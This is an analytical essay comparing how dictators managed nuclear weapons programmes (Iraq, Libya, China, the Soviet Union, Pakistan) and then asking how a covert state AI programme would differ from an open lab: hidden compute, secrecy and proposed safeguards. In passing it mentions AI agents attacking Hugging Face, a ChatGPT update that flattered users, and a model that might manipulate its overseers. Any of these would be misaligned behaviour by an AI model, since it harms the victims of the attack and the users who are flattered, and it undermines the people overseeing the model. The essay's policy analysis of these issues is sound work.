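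Good management, in this account, means giving scientists ample resources, letting them control how they work and winning their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. By contrast, Hymans thinks the usual remedy for a principal-agent problem, offering rewards and threatening penalties, can destroy the professional motives that make difficult research possible.

### Iraq under Hussein Kamel

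Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, presents Iraq as a clear example. Saddam Hussein had put Iraq's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. After Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor in June 1981, Saddam released Jafar and put him in charge of a secret weapons project. The attack had angered Iraqi scientists, who were determined to succeed, and Hymans says the work went well for a while.

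According to Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in May 1987. Kamel abandoned the main technical approach for another, which made much of the earlier work useless. He also set scientists against one another and had them repeat work their colleagues had already done.

That year Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led one of the teams, how long he needed to get a first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one, because he was afraid of displeasing Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days. Obeidi's team rushed the job, and an expensive part cracked on its first test.

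By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent about $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Hymans told Keck in an interview for The Diplomat (*Jacques E. C. Hymans*) that Iraqi scientists had split into factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it.

### China, Yugoslavia and Argentina

China looks like an exception. It was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao Zedong, but it tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its original target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." Nie protected his scientists from political campaigns and valued expertise above political reliability, which was unusual in Maoist China.

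Nie could do this partly because the Communist Party was still strong enough to restrain Mao sometimes. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against the party's own officials and experts, and the authorities sent leading nuclear scientists to work on pig farms. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would have finished on schedule in 1967, which would have been too late. China's nuclear submarine project, which Nie's team had not completed in time, suffered badly.

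The Chinese case supports the claim that scientists need protection from politics. It supports the claim about institutions less strongly, because the outcome depended so much on one man and a margin of about two years.

In 1974, after India tested a nuclear device, Yugoslavia's president, Josip Broz Tito, ordered his scientists to build a bomb. By then thousands of scientists and engineers had moved to the West, where many had trained under programmes for peaceful nuclear research. Many of those who stayed were reluctant to help, because they feared that exposure would cut them off from scientists in other countries. Tito's rule may have made those who left keener to go, but better pay abroad could explain much of the emigration.

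Argentina isn't among the 17 projects, because Hymans concluded that it never had a weapons programme. In 1948 its president, Juan Perón, entrusted secret nuclear research to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who had published no peer-reviewed papers. Richter built a large laboratory on an island in the Andes. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Argentine physicists could have warned Perón, but he had alienated them by backing Richter so strongly. Meddling can't explain the failure, because Richter had money and a free hand, but Perón needed someone competent to check Richter's work.

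### Rulers who didn't know

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used archives and fieldwork to study the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear weapons programmes from the scientists' side as well as the rulers'. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books called the resulting book the most detailed study of the two programmes they had seen. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, a summary of her findings, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) says that most of the time, scientists ran both programmes without interference from the ruler.

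Neither Saddam nor Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, understood nuclear science, and their scientists told them only part of what was happening. The scientists weren't always sure what their rulers wanted either, and some Iraqis joked that they were working on "unclear physics". Both men had also weakened state institutions to make themselves harder to overthrow, which left their governments bad at planning a complicated project, carrying it out and reviewing the results.

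In 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 but didn't specify what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline. After much shouting they reorganised the programme, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam about the delay. When they could no longer hide it, they blamed another agency. Saddam put the head of that agency, Kamel, in charge of the weapons programme. Kamel later threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, but never carried out the threat.

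Libya was in worse shape because Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s. Scientists often didn't come to work, and the regime couldn't easily dismiss them because it had so few. It hired foreigners, including Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Telephones, photocopiers and expensive laboratory equipment broke down, and nobody knew how to repair them.

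After Libya gave up its programme in 2003, international inspectors found much of the imported equipment still in its packing crates. Hymans cites the crates as a sign of mismanagement, but Braut-Hegghammer says that staff left some equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. If so, leaving that equipment packed may have been a sensible decision.

### Telling the two explanations apart

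Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that personal rule weakens the state, but they disagree about what then harms a weapons programme most. Hymans emphasises rulers and their favourites who intervene too much, while Braut-Hegghammer emphasises a state that can't plan the work or find out how it is going. The explanations overlap because people who fear a ruler or his favourites conceal things from them. Obeidi, for example, gave Kamel a false estimate out of fear, which left Kamel worse informed.

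The timing of Iraq's progress could show whether the project's main problem was meddling or a lack of oversight and capacity. If it was meddling, the project should have done well from 1981 to 1987, while Saddam mostly left it alone, and worse under Kamel. If it was a lack of oversight and capacity, the project should have done badly in those years and might have improved under someone who demanded results.

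Hymans reports the first pattern, and Braut-Hegghammer reports something close to the second. She says the programme was beginning to make progress after the reorganisation, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. Hymans criticises Kamel for the same purchases, because he made them so openly that foreign governments noticed.

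Dated test results from both periods would help to settle this, as would a record of which delays followed an order from above and which came from missing parts or skills. Comparing laboratory records with what the scientists told their superiors would show whether they concealed more under Kamel. He clearly didn't end the false reporting, since he wrongly told Saddam in autumn 1990 that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb.

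How close Iraq was to a bomb also matters, because a project a few years from success would be poor evidence that a ruler's meddling is fatal. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that despite gross inefficiency Iraq had reached the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability within a decade of the Israeli raid. She believes it would probably have had weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans replies that a bomb wasn't close, and that Saddam had apparently given up on his scientists by then. Saddam invaded Kuwait without waiting for them to finish, and when American bombing began, the regime kept leading nuclear workers in their facilities as human shields. The war ended the programme before anyone could find out whether it would have succeeded.

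Libya is easier to judge and fits Braut-Hegghammer's explanation better. Staff there seldom turned up for work, so the ruler's meddling could not have done much extra damage.

### Beria, Khan and the Kims

The Soviet Union is the hardest case for Hymans. In 1945 Joseph Stalin gave control of the bomb project to Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, and the project succeeded in four years. Only the United States did it faster. Beria could still harm scientists. The eminent physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained about him to Stalin in 1945 and lost his institute the following year.

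Hymans answers with the work of the historian David Holloway, who found that physicists kept their autonomy inside the system that the police state built around them. Matthew Fuhrmann objected in an academic discussion of the book that if physicists could do so under Stalin, respect for scientists doesn't depend on having a legal-rational state (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*). Hymans has argued that Soviet communism, for all its faults, was a variation on the bureaucratic European state and was therefore good at large scientific projects.

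Unlike Saddam and Perón, Beria also had detailed information about the American project from Soviet spies, so he could compare what his scientists told him with what had worked in the United States. The Soviet success is therefore consistent with both Braut-Hegghammer's emphasis on information and Hymans's emphasis on autonomy, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that scientists can't do good work under threat.

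Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's president, started its project in 1972, and General Zia-ul-Haq continued it after seizing power in 1977. The table's figure of 18 years counts to the point when Pakistan reportedly had usable but untested weapons. Counting to its first test, in 1998, gives 26 years. Both figures fit Hymans's claim that neo-patrimonial states can succeed but usually take a long time.

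A. Q. Khan, one of the project's leaders, had stolen technology from a European company where he had worked. In Pakistan he had a lot of freedom, which probably helped him to get results. He also used his position to sell nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Leaving experts alone therefore carries a risk that Hymans's measure of efficiency doesn't capture, because it counts only how long a country takes to get its bomb.

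North Korea, which the Kim family has ruled since 1948, was slower still. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, largely failed, and Hymans dates its success to a second, barely adequate test in 2009. In 2012 he called its nuclear capability "measly" and doubted that it had a working arsenal. North Korea then carried out four more nuclear tests by 2017, the last far more powerful than the others, and tested intercontinental-range missiles that year. Hymans was right that a personal dictatorship would take a long time, but he underestimated what it could achieve by persisting.

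### What the critics said and how Hymans replied

Fuhrmann questioned how much anyone can generalise from a handful of detailed cases. Four such cases can show that management mattered in those countries, but not how much compared with other causes. Hymans agreed that the subject needs more cases. He also recommended comparing technologies within a country, an idea he took from another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani.

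Kampani asked why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons under Saddam but failed to build a nuclear bomb. The missile and chemical projects may have been easier, or may have relied more on known methods that even frightened staff could follow. Their success at least shows that Saddam's rule wasn't enough by itself to ruin a weapons programme. Kampani blamed the bomb programme's failure partly on weak industry, a shortage of skilled people and Jafar's own authoritarian management. Kampani also thought Mao's government interfered with its scientists more than Saddam's did, yet China got the bomb.

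Hymans himself says that measurement is another weakness. As a rough test, he used an index of government capacity, on which ten of the 17 countries scored low. Leaving out Iran, four of the nine low scorers succeeded, compared with six of the seven others. If capacity made no difference, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would still occur about one time in eight. Moving the Soviet Union into the low group, as Fuhrmann's description of it suggests, raises that chance to about one in five.

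Speed fits the theory better. The low scorers that succeeded took between 9 and 29 years, while most of the others took 6 or less. But many low scorers also had less industry to build on, which would slow a project even if nobody interfered.

Hymans prefers detailed judgements by experts on each country, but other researchers can't easily repeat them. India, for instance, scored about the same as Yugoslavia on the index, but Hymans treats it as a legal-rational state because it inherited a strong civil service from British rule. He may well be right, but an analyst who already knows that India succeeded is more likely to notice the strengths of its institutions. A fairer test would have people classify each state from evidence that predates its project, without knowing how the project ended.

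Outside pressure could also explain the change around 1970, when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Hymans points out that inspections and export controls remained weak until the early 1990s, long after projects had begun to slow. Iraq, for example, hid an enormous programme from inspectors. But he accepts that the treaty closed the easiest routes to a bomb, and he told Keck that controls have had some effect in recent years. Even weak controls might have added years to projects by forcing countries to buy in secret.

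*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from International Security, says that military attacks may halt a programme temporarily but don't always have the intended result. The raid on Osiraq, for example, seems to have persuaded Saddam to commit to building a bomb, according to both Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer. If the main example of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment in 2010, sabotage can't explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s.

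However, outsiders helped to end some projects. South Korea gave up under American pressure in the 1970s, and Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007. Both failures are weak evidence of what the countries' rulers would have achieved if left alone.

Fuhrmann also thought Hymans had dismissed leaders' determination too quickly. The United States built its bomb during a world war, while Brazil's need for one declined as its security improved. Hymans replied that he had included only countries that had made a firm decision, and that determination can do harm as well as good, as Mao's did. France succeeded even though several of its prime ministers were half-hearted. Money was not decisive either, because the countries that failed were on average considerably richer per person when they started than those that succeeded.

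Iran's case shows why it is hard to rule out motive as an explanation for slow progress. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, and later ones moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Iran still hadn't tested one when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, 40 years after the date Hymans gives for the programme's start. Poor management may be part of the reason, but Iran's leaders apparently chose some of the delay, since American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003.

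Hymans's most important reply to McAllister and colleagues was that "institutions are not destiny". Kampani had argued that neo-patrimonial rule was a necessary but not sufficient condition for failure, and Hymans accepted this as a good summary of his view. He said exceptional people could offset the effect of institutions, as Nie did, or make it much worse, as Kamel did. This makes the theory more believable but less useful for prediction, because an outsider can rarely know in advance which kind of manager a ruler will appoint.

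### Lessons for other technical projects

Obeidi's false estimate has the widest relevance, because any large project can go wrong in the same way if its leader punishes bad news and can't judge the work himself. Engineers at a company risk losing a promotion rather than going to prison, so they are less tempted to lie. But they may still keep quiet about problems, and a leader can easily mistake their silence for agreement.

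Rulers made the opposite mistake with Richter and Khan, giving them freedom without checking their work. Kampani argues that scientific institutions succeed because they limit a ruler's ability to interfere and also review the scientists, which makes fraud and honest mistakes less likely to survive. A technical leader therefore needs both protection from arbitrary orders and review by competent people whose jobs don't depend on him.

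Scientists in democracies can usually leave their jobs more easily than Iraqi scientists could, so a chief executive who behaved like Kamel would probably lose his best researchers to a competitor before he could ruin their work.

AI developers also find out sooner than weapons scientists do whether something works. A bomb project may go for years without a decisive test, whereas AI researchers can test a new model within days and compare it with its rivals. DeepSeek, for example, abandoned training on Huawei chips after its attempts failed, while Iraq's scientists concealed their lack of progress for years. This advantage is much smaller when researchers are looking for rare dangers, but the time bomb projects took is still a poor guide to how long badly led AI research would take.

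A fast project can still be unsafe. By Hymans's measure, the Soviet programme was the second most efficient nuclear weapons project in history. It exposed thousands of workers to dangerous doses of radiation, and managers at its Mayak plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers used for drinking water.

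## How a covert state AI programme would differ from an open commercial lab

A covert AI programme would be a state project whose existence or purpose the government hid from outsiders. Similar secrecy at the Mayak plant was part of the reason managers could dump waste into a river for years, because villagers downstream didn't know what to complain about. Nobody has publicly documented a covert programme at the frontier of AI, so any comparison with commercial labs has to rest on theory, modelling and the history of other secret projects. A well-hidden programme would leave no public evidence, so the lack of such evidence is not a good reason to think that no programme exists.

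Commercial labs aren't completely open either. A company can keep its best model for its own use, and a speculative essay, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, argues that one might do so just as its AI began to speed up AI research dramatically. The company might want to avoid alarming the public, spurring competitors or inviting a government takeover. The essay calls this plausible but somewhat unlikely, because the company would still need investors and enormous data centres, and its employees might talk. A state can fund a project without investors and jail people who talk.

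| | Open commercial lab | Covert state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can leave | Almost anyone, often to a competitor | Only people the state agrees to release |
| Who can report a problem | Staff, former staff, users and outside testers | Staff, to officials inside the programme |
| Who can stop the work | Executives, and sometimes a board committee, regulator or court | The ruler or the official in charge |
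| What corrects technical errors | Internal tests, users, rivals and public benchmarks | Internal tests and comparison with published work |
| How much computing power it has | As much as investors and customers will pay for | As much as the state can hide |
| Who bears the cost of failure | Investors, executives and anyone the product harms | Mostly taxpayers and victims, who may never learn the cause |

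### Staff who can't leave or complain

Researchers at a commercial lab who object to an executive's conduct can move to a competitor, and the rest of the industry will probably notice. Leaving a secret project is harder, and other people learn less from it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in late 1944, after concluding that Germany would not build one. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. He had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't prompt them to reconsider.

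By keeping its staff, a covert programme could avoid much of the damage that departures do at companies such as OpenAI. In a job that takes two years to learn, cutting annual departures from 30% of the team to 5% would raise the share of fully productive staff from 55% to 90%. But a covert programme can't recruit openly, and people who stay because they have no choice may not work well, as Hymans argued about dictators' nuclear scientists.

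Anyone in a covert programme who reported a problem to a journalist or an outside researcher would probably be committing a crime, so warnings could only go up the hierarchy, possibly to the person responsible for the problem. Even an employee of an open lab might struggle to be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that outsiders could dismiss a claim that AI had begun to accelerate research as more industry hype, and would more readily believe a report of actual harm. An employee of a covert programme would also have to convince outsiders that the programme existed.

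A judge can't halt a project the court doesn't know about. California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack because the victim disclosed the break-in and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents. The victim of a similar attack by a covert programme might notice the damage but never find out whom to sue. However, the ruler or official in charge could stop a covert programme more easily than most chief executives could stop theirs, because there would be no shareholders to satisfy and no customers waiting for the product.

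### Secrecy and know-how

Technical work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside someone experienced and find hard to write down. In her paper *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the success of a biological weapons programme depends on its social environment and on how its leaders organise and manage the work. She found the same constraints in large state programmes, in South Africa's smaller one and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. They matter even more in covert programmes, because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. For her book of the same title, she interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists and studied archives.

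A government that fears spies normally divides staff into compartments and tells each group only what it needs to know. This limits what a spy can learn, but also what staff can learn from each other. In a team of 100 people, 4,950 pairs of colleagues can discuss their work, but only 450 pairs can if a manager splits the team into ten isolated groups of ten. A researcher in one group may spend weeks on a fault that somebody in another group has already fixed.

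A lack of expertise should hinder a covert AI programme less than a covert bioweapons programme. Living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to handling, whereas a programmer can copy code exactly. A covert AI programme could also study published papers and download models with public weights. It would still need people who know what to do when a large training run goes wrong. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, new technologies, including AI, don't remove the expertise barrier in bioweapons work because they require new expertise of their own.

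The Manhattan Project suggests that a state can hide a programme from outsiders and still let its scientists discuss the work with each other. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, and most didn't know its purpose. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, also wanted to strictly limit what scientists inside Los Alamos could tell each other. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him to let them discuss problems across divisions, including at a weekly colloquium. In 1944 measurements showed that the plutonium from the project's reactors wouldn't work in the simplest type of bomb. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design within weeks. This would probably have taken longer if most of his staff had never heard of that design.

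Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young man, later recalled that workers enriching uranium at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee didn't know that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. They were preparing to store uranium solutions in dangerous amounts until a visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed. He also recalled a group of young technicians who solved three problems in nine months without knowing what their calculations were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months. Feynman was speaking three decades later, and not all of the improvement came from knowing the purpose, because the group had also found a better way to organise its calculations.

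The openness at Los Alamos also helped the Soviet Union. Two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Groves was right about the risk, but restricting what his own scientists could tell each other might have done more harm by delaying the American bomb.

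A covert AI programme could copy this arrangement if its ruler trusted the scientists enough to let them talk. Its staff might find capability errors fairly well, since they could run public benchmarks in private and compare the results with other developers' scores. They would have more trouble finding mistakes they all shared. Few secret programmes could match Los Alamos, which had many of the world's best physicists to argue with one another.

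### Why secrecy can help a risky idea

*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why secretive agencies have produced radical inventions when most research finds that openness encourages innovation. The model agency has two people, a researcher with an unproven idea and her manager. A pilot study would improve the idea and give imperfect evidence of whether it would work. The study brings political damage, such as a scandal if it looks wasteful or unethical, and putting the finished product into use brings more. Whoever authorises a step takes the full damage from it, while the other person takes a smaller share for working at the same agency.

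A researcher in a secret agency can run a pilot without telling her manager, then ask him to approve the product if the results are good, whereas in an open agency she needs his approval before she starts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the pilot costs 3 and using the product costs 4 for whoever authorises each step, while the other person bears a fifth of that cost. The pilot has a 40% chance of good results, in which case the product is worth 10 to each of them. If the manager authorises the pilot, his expected gain from the product is 0.4 × (10 − 4), or 2.4. This is less than the pilot's cost of 3, so he refuses. If the researcher runs the pilot secretly, her expected gain is 0.4 × (10 − 0.8), or about 3.7. This is more than 3, so she goes ahead, knowing that he will bear most of the cost of using the product.

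The manager also benefits, since he expects the same 2.4 but loses only 0.6 for a pilot he didn't authorise. He doesn't ask what the researcher is doing, even if asking takes no effort and would reveal everything, because he would then have to stop the pilot or take responsibility for it, and either would leave him worse off. The secrecy suits both of them even though they want exactly the same thing, whereas in the usual principal-agent problem a subordinate hides things because she wants something different from her boss.

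Under the model, secret research is expected to fail more often than open research but occasionally produce something extraordinary. A researcher in the model can also exaggerate results that no one else sees, so the manager needs what Joseph and Poznansky call an "unscrupulous patriot", someone who is untroubled by controversial experiments but wouldn't want the country to use a product that didn't work.

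One of Joseph and Poznansky's two main cases is CORONA, the first American spy satellite. The secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, ruled that nobody could build even a mock-up without his approval, and he refused to start a proper development programme. The project's supporters then planned to continue it under the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). But before officials had approved the move, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which changed the officials' minds about satellites. Joseph and Poznansky treat what followed as effectively a separate case. CORONA is therefore better evidence that an open agency can reject a good idea than that secrecy rescued the project.

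The other case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, which began in 1953 under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb. His team gave people LSD without their knowledge. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, authorised the programme but seems never to have asked about the most controversial experiments. One victim, Frank Olson, died in a fall from a hotel window nine days after he was drugged. Dulles criticised Gottlieb's judgement in a letter, but the experiments continued. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful and abandoned the idea, as the model predicts, but by then the experiments had already harmed people.

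MKULTRA's harm fell mostly on people who had no say in it. In the model, harm to outsiders matters only if it causes trouble for the researcher or the manager, and both can expect less trouble if outsiders never find out. Responsibility was also uneven within the CIA. Victims' families could pursue a case against Gottlieb but not against his superior, Richard Helms, because nobody alleged that Helms had taken part directly in the drugging. Investors in a commercial lab at least know they are taking a risk, and people harmed by its products can usually identify the company.

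Joseph and Poznansky's model compares secret and open government agencies, so it is only partly relevant to a choice between a covert programme and a commercial lab. They acknowledge that private companies often encourage the risky spending that would get a civil servant into trouble. Investors have put billions of dollars into AI ideas that many experts thought would fail, so secrecy would probably help risky projects less in AI than it did in satellites. It might help more in a country where officials punish failed projects. The pilot study may also be the dangerous part of an AI project, because a model can do damage during testing, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

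### How much computing power a state could hide

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has produced the most detailed public estimates of a covert programme's prospects. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Because either country might cheat, the group estimated how far a hidden project could get.

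It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each matching the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 of these at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The world total is close to the same group's 2025 projection. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million by the end of 2027, with the stock growing 2.25 times a year.

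About half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, so the covert project would have 200 times less computing power for research than everyone else combined. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on what still needs work, estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go six times slower with ten times less computing power (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times slower).

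If every tenfold cut slowed progress sixfold, a 200-fold gap would slow it by a factor of about 62, since 200 is 10 to the power 2.3 and 6 to the power 2.3 is 62. A year of research at the faster pace would take the covert project about 62 years. The ends of the interval give factors of 18 and 120. The table repeats the calculation for two larger hidden stocks.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Gap in computing power for research | Times slower | Using the ends of the 80% interval |
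|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 | 62 | 18 to 120 |
| 1.5 million | 67 | 26 | 10 to 44 |
| 3 million | 33 | 15 | 7 to 24 |

The middle row uses the group's median estimate before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project. A comment on the AI Futures Project's post quotes the full estimate, that China could secretly keep 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The last row uses the 1.5% given in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario. According to that summary, the group calculated that a project with that share would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion that gave its country a decisive advantage.

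All of these slowdown figures are estimates. The first is the least reliable because the group estimated the effect of a tenfold cut, and nobody knows whether the same rule holds for a 200-fold one. The true gap could be wider, because a very small project might be unable to train the largest models, or narrower, because it might copy methods that larger developers had discovered. The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that most of its uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how quickly software is improving now.

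One commenter objected that if a human brain does about as much computation as one H100, 1.5 million hidden H100s could in principle support a huge number of human-level minds, so better algorithms might matter more than extra chips. Someone replied that algorithms can spread to a covert project but chips can't, which is why the plan limits algorithmic progress while letting the legal stock of chips grow. Legal developers would also be holding back under such an agreement, so the covert project wouldn't have to keep pace with full-speed research.

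A state that didn't need to hide its AI programme could do far more. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year now, and the Apollo programme's at 0.8%, or $244 billion. At the price it gives for H100-level performance, those budgets would buy the equivalent of roughly 2.7 million and 5.4 million H100s a year. A national project of that size could keep its research secret, but it could hardly hide its existence.

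If a covert project were already 62 times slower because it had less computing power, a meddling leader who halved its speed would make it 124 times slower, but it would be far behind either way. Between two projects with equal computing power, the same mistake would mean that the badly led one took two years to do what the other did in one. If a tenfold cut in computing power does make a project six times slower, the badly led project would need about 2.4 times as many chips to match the other's speed. Leadership therefore matters most among the few developers with similar resources, and in a state programme large enough to compete with them.

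### Whether a covert programme would be safer

If nobody outside a covert programme can use its model, the model won't flatter millions of people or help strangers make fake nude images of women from photographs. The programme would also have no launch deadline and no customers to lose, so its staff could in theory test a model for a year. State protection might also make theft less likely. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from foreign governments without state help.

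Users, journalists and courts help find an open commercial lab's mistakes. OpenAI's testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong with the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, but users noticed within days that it flattered them. A covert programme would have to rely on its own staff to find such faults, and they might never see the model in enough different situations. All its models would be for internal use, where commercial labs' safety rules are weakest. Its officials could also give a model access to weapons, surveillance or police records without public debate.

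Political deadlines and fear of rivals could rush a covert state programme in place of commercial pressure. The Manhattan Project's managers scheduled the first bomb test so that President Truman would know the result while he was meeting Stalin at Potsdam. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several of the project's scientists later came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven its less cautious decisions. They had accepted what they estimated was a small risk that the test would ignite the atmosphere. If several countries ran covert AI programmes, each would know even less about the others than companies know about their competitors, and officials who wanted more money would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

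A shortage of chips could help safety work by slowing progress, which would leave more time to study each model before building the next. But it could also hinder that work, because every safety experiment would use chips from a small stock, and a leader who already felt behind might resent each one. Commercial labs have the same conflict over chips, but OpenAI's Superalignment researchers could complain publicly about a shortage after they left.

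### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what could make a single American government project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Such a project would need secrecy but would not necessarily be covert, since Congress would know about it and set some of its rules. Its clear safety advantage over today's industry is that it could set a single threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing ground to a less careful American company, though it would still have foreign rivals.

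Under her proposals, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by telling a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior officials would have to approve a longer pause, and a board would have the final say. A spy could use the rule to sabotage the project. Her fallback is to let staff request an urgent review instead, which would make sabotage harder but delay the response to a real danger.

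Employees who disagreed with a decision could also use a formal dissent process. She models this on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections, ideally with members from outside the objector's chain of command. A representative would present the case so that the employee could stay anonymous, and the employee could appeal. Boisjoly could have used a process like this before the Challenger launch, but only if the panel had been able to meet that evening.

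Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and particular internal uses. Technical teams would have to argue, with evidence, that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Both steps would be required before and after the first stage of training, before anyone used the model internally and before it received new permissions. By comparison, the four physicists who advised the committee on using the atomic bomb in 1945 weren't full members, and their recommendations weren't binding.

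A special inspector general with technical staff would check whether people followed the rules. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage but not decide whether to accept it, so that enthusiasm for the next model wouldn't influence its estimates. Another body, separate from the developers, would assess foreign progress, because developers could exaggerate it to justify haste.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to prove that a model much more capable than today's is safe. If the board applied the rules strictly, it would have to pause the project, perhaps for a long time. A government that had started the project to beat a rival might appoint more agreeable board members rather than accept a pause. Qualified members would be hard to find anyway, since many of the people who understand frontier models would already be working on the project.

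A fully covert programme could adopt the staff's right to pause and the dissent panel, because neither needs outsiders. The board and the inspector would be much weaker if the ruler they were meant to restrain could secretly dismiss them. Even a legislature that knows about a programme may not supervise it closely. Joseph and Poznansky quote an official of the GAO, Congress's auditor, who said in 2001 that the GAO had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s. They argue that legislators, like the manager in their model, may avoid looking because they want the invention but don't want to approve how somebody gets it.
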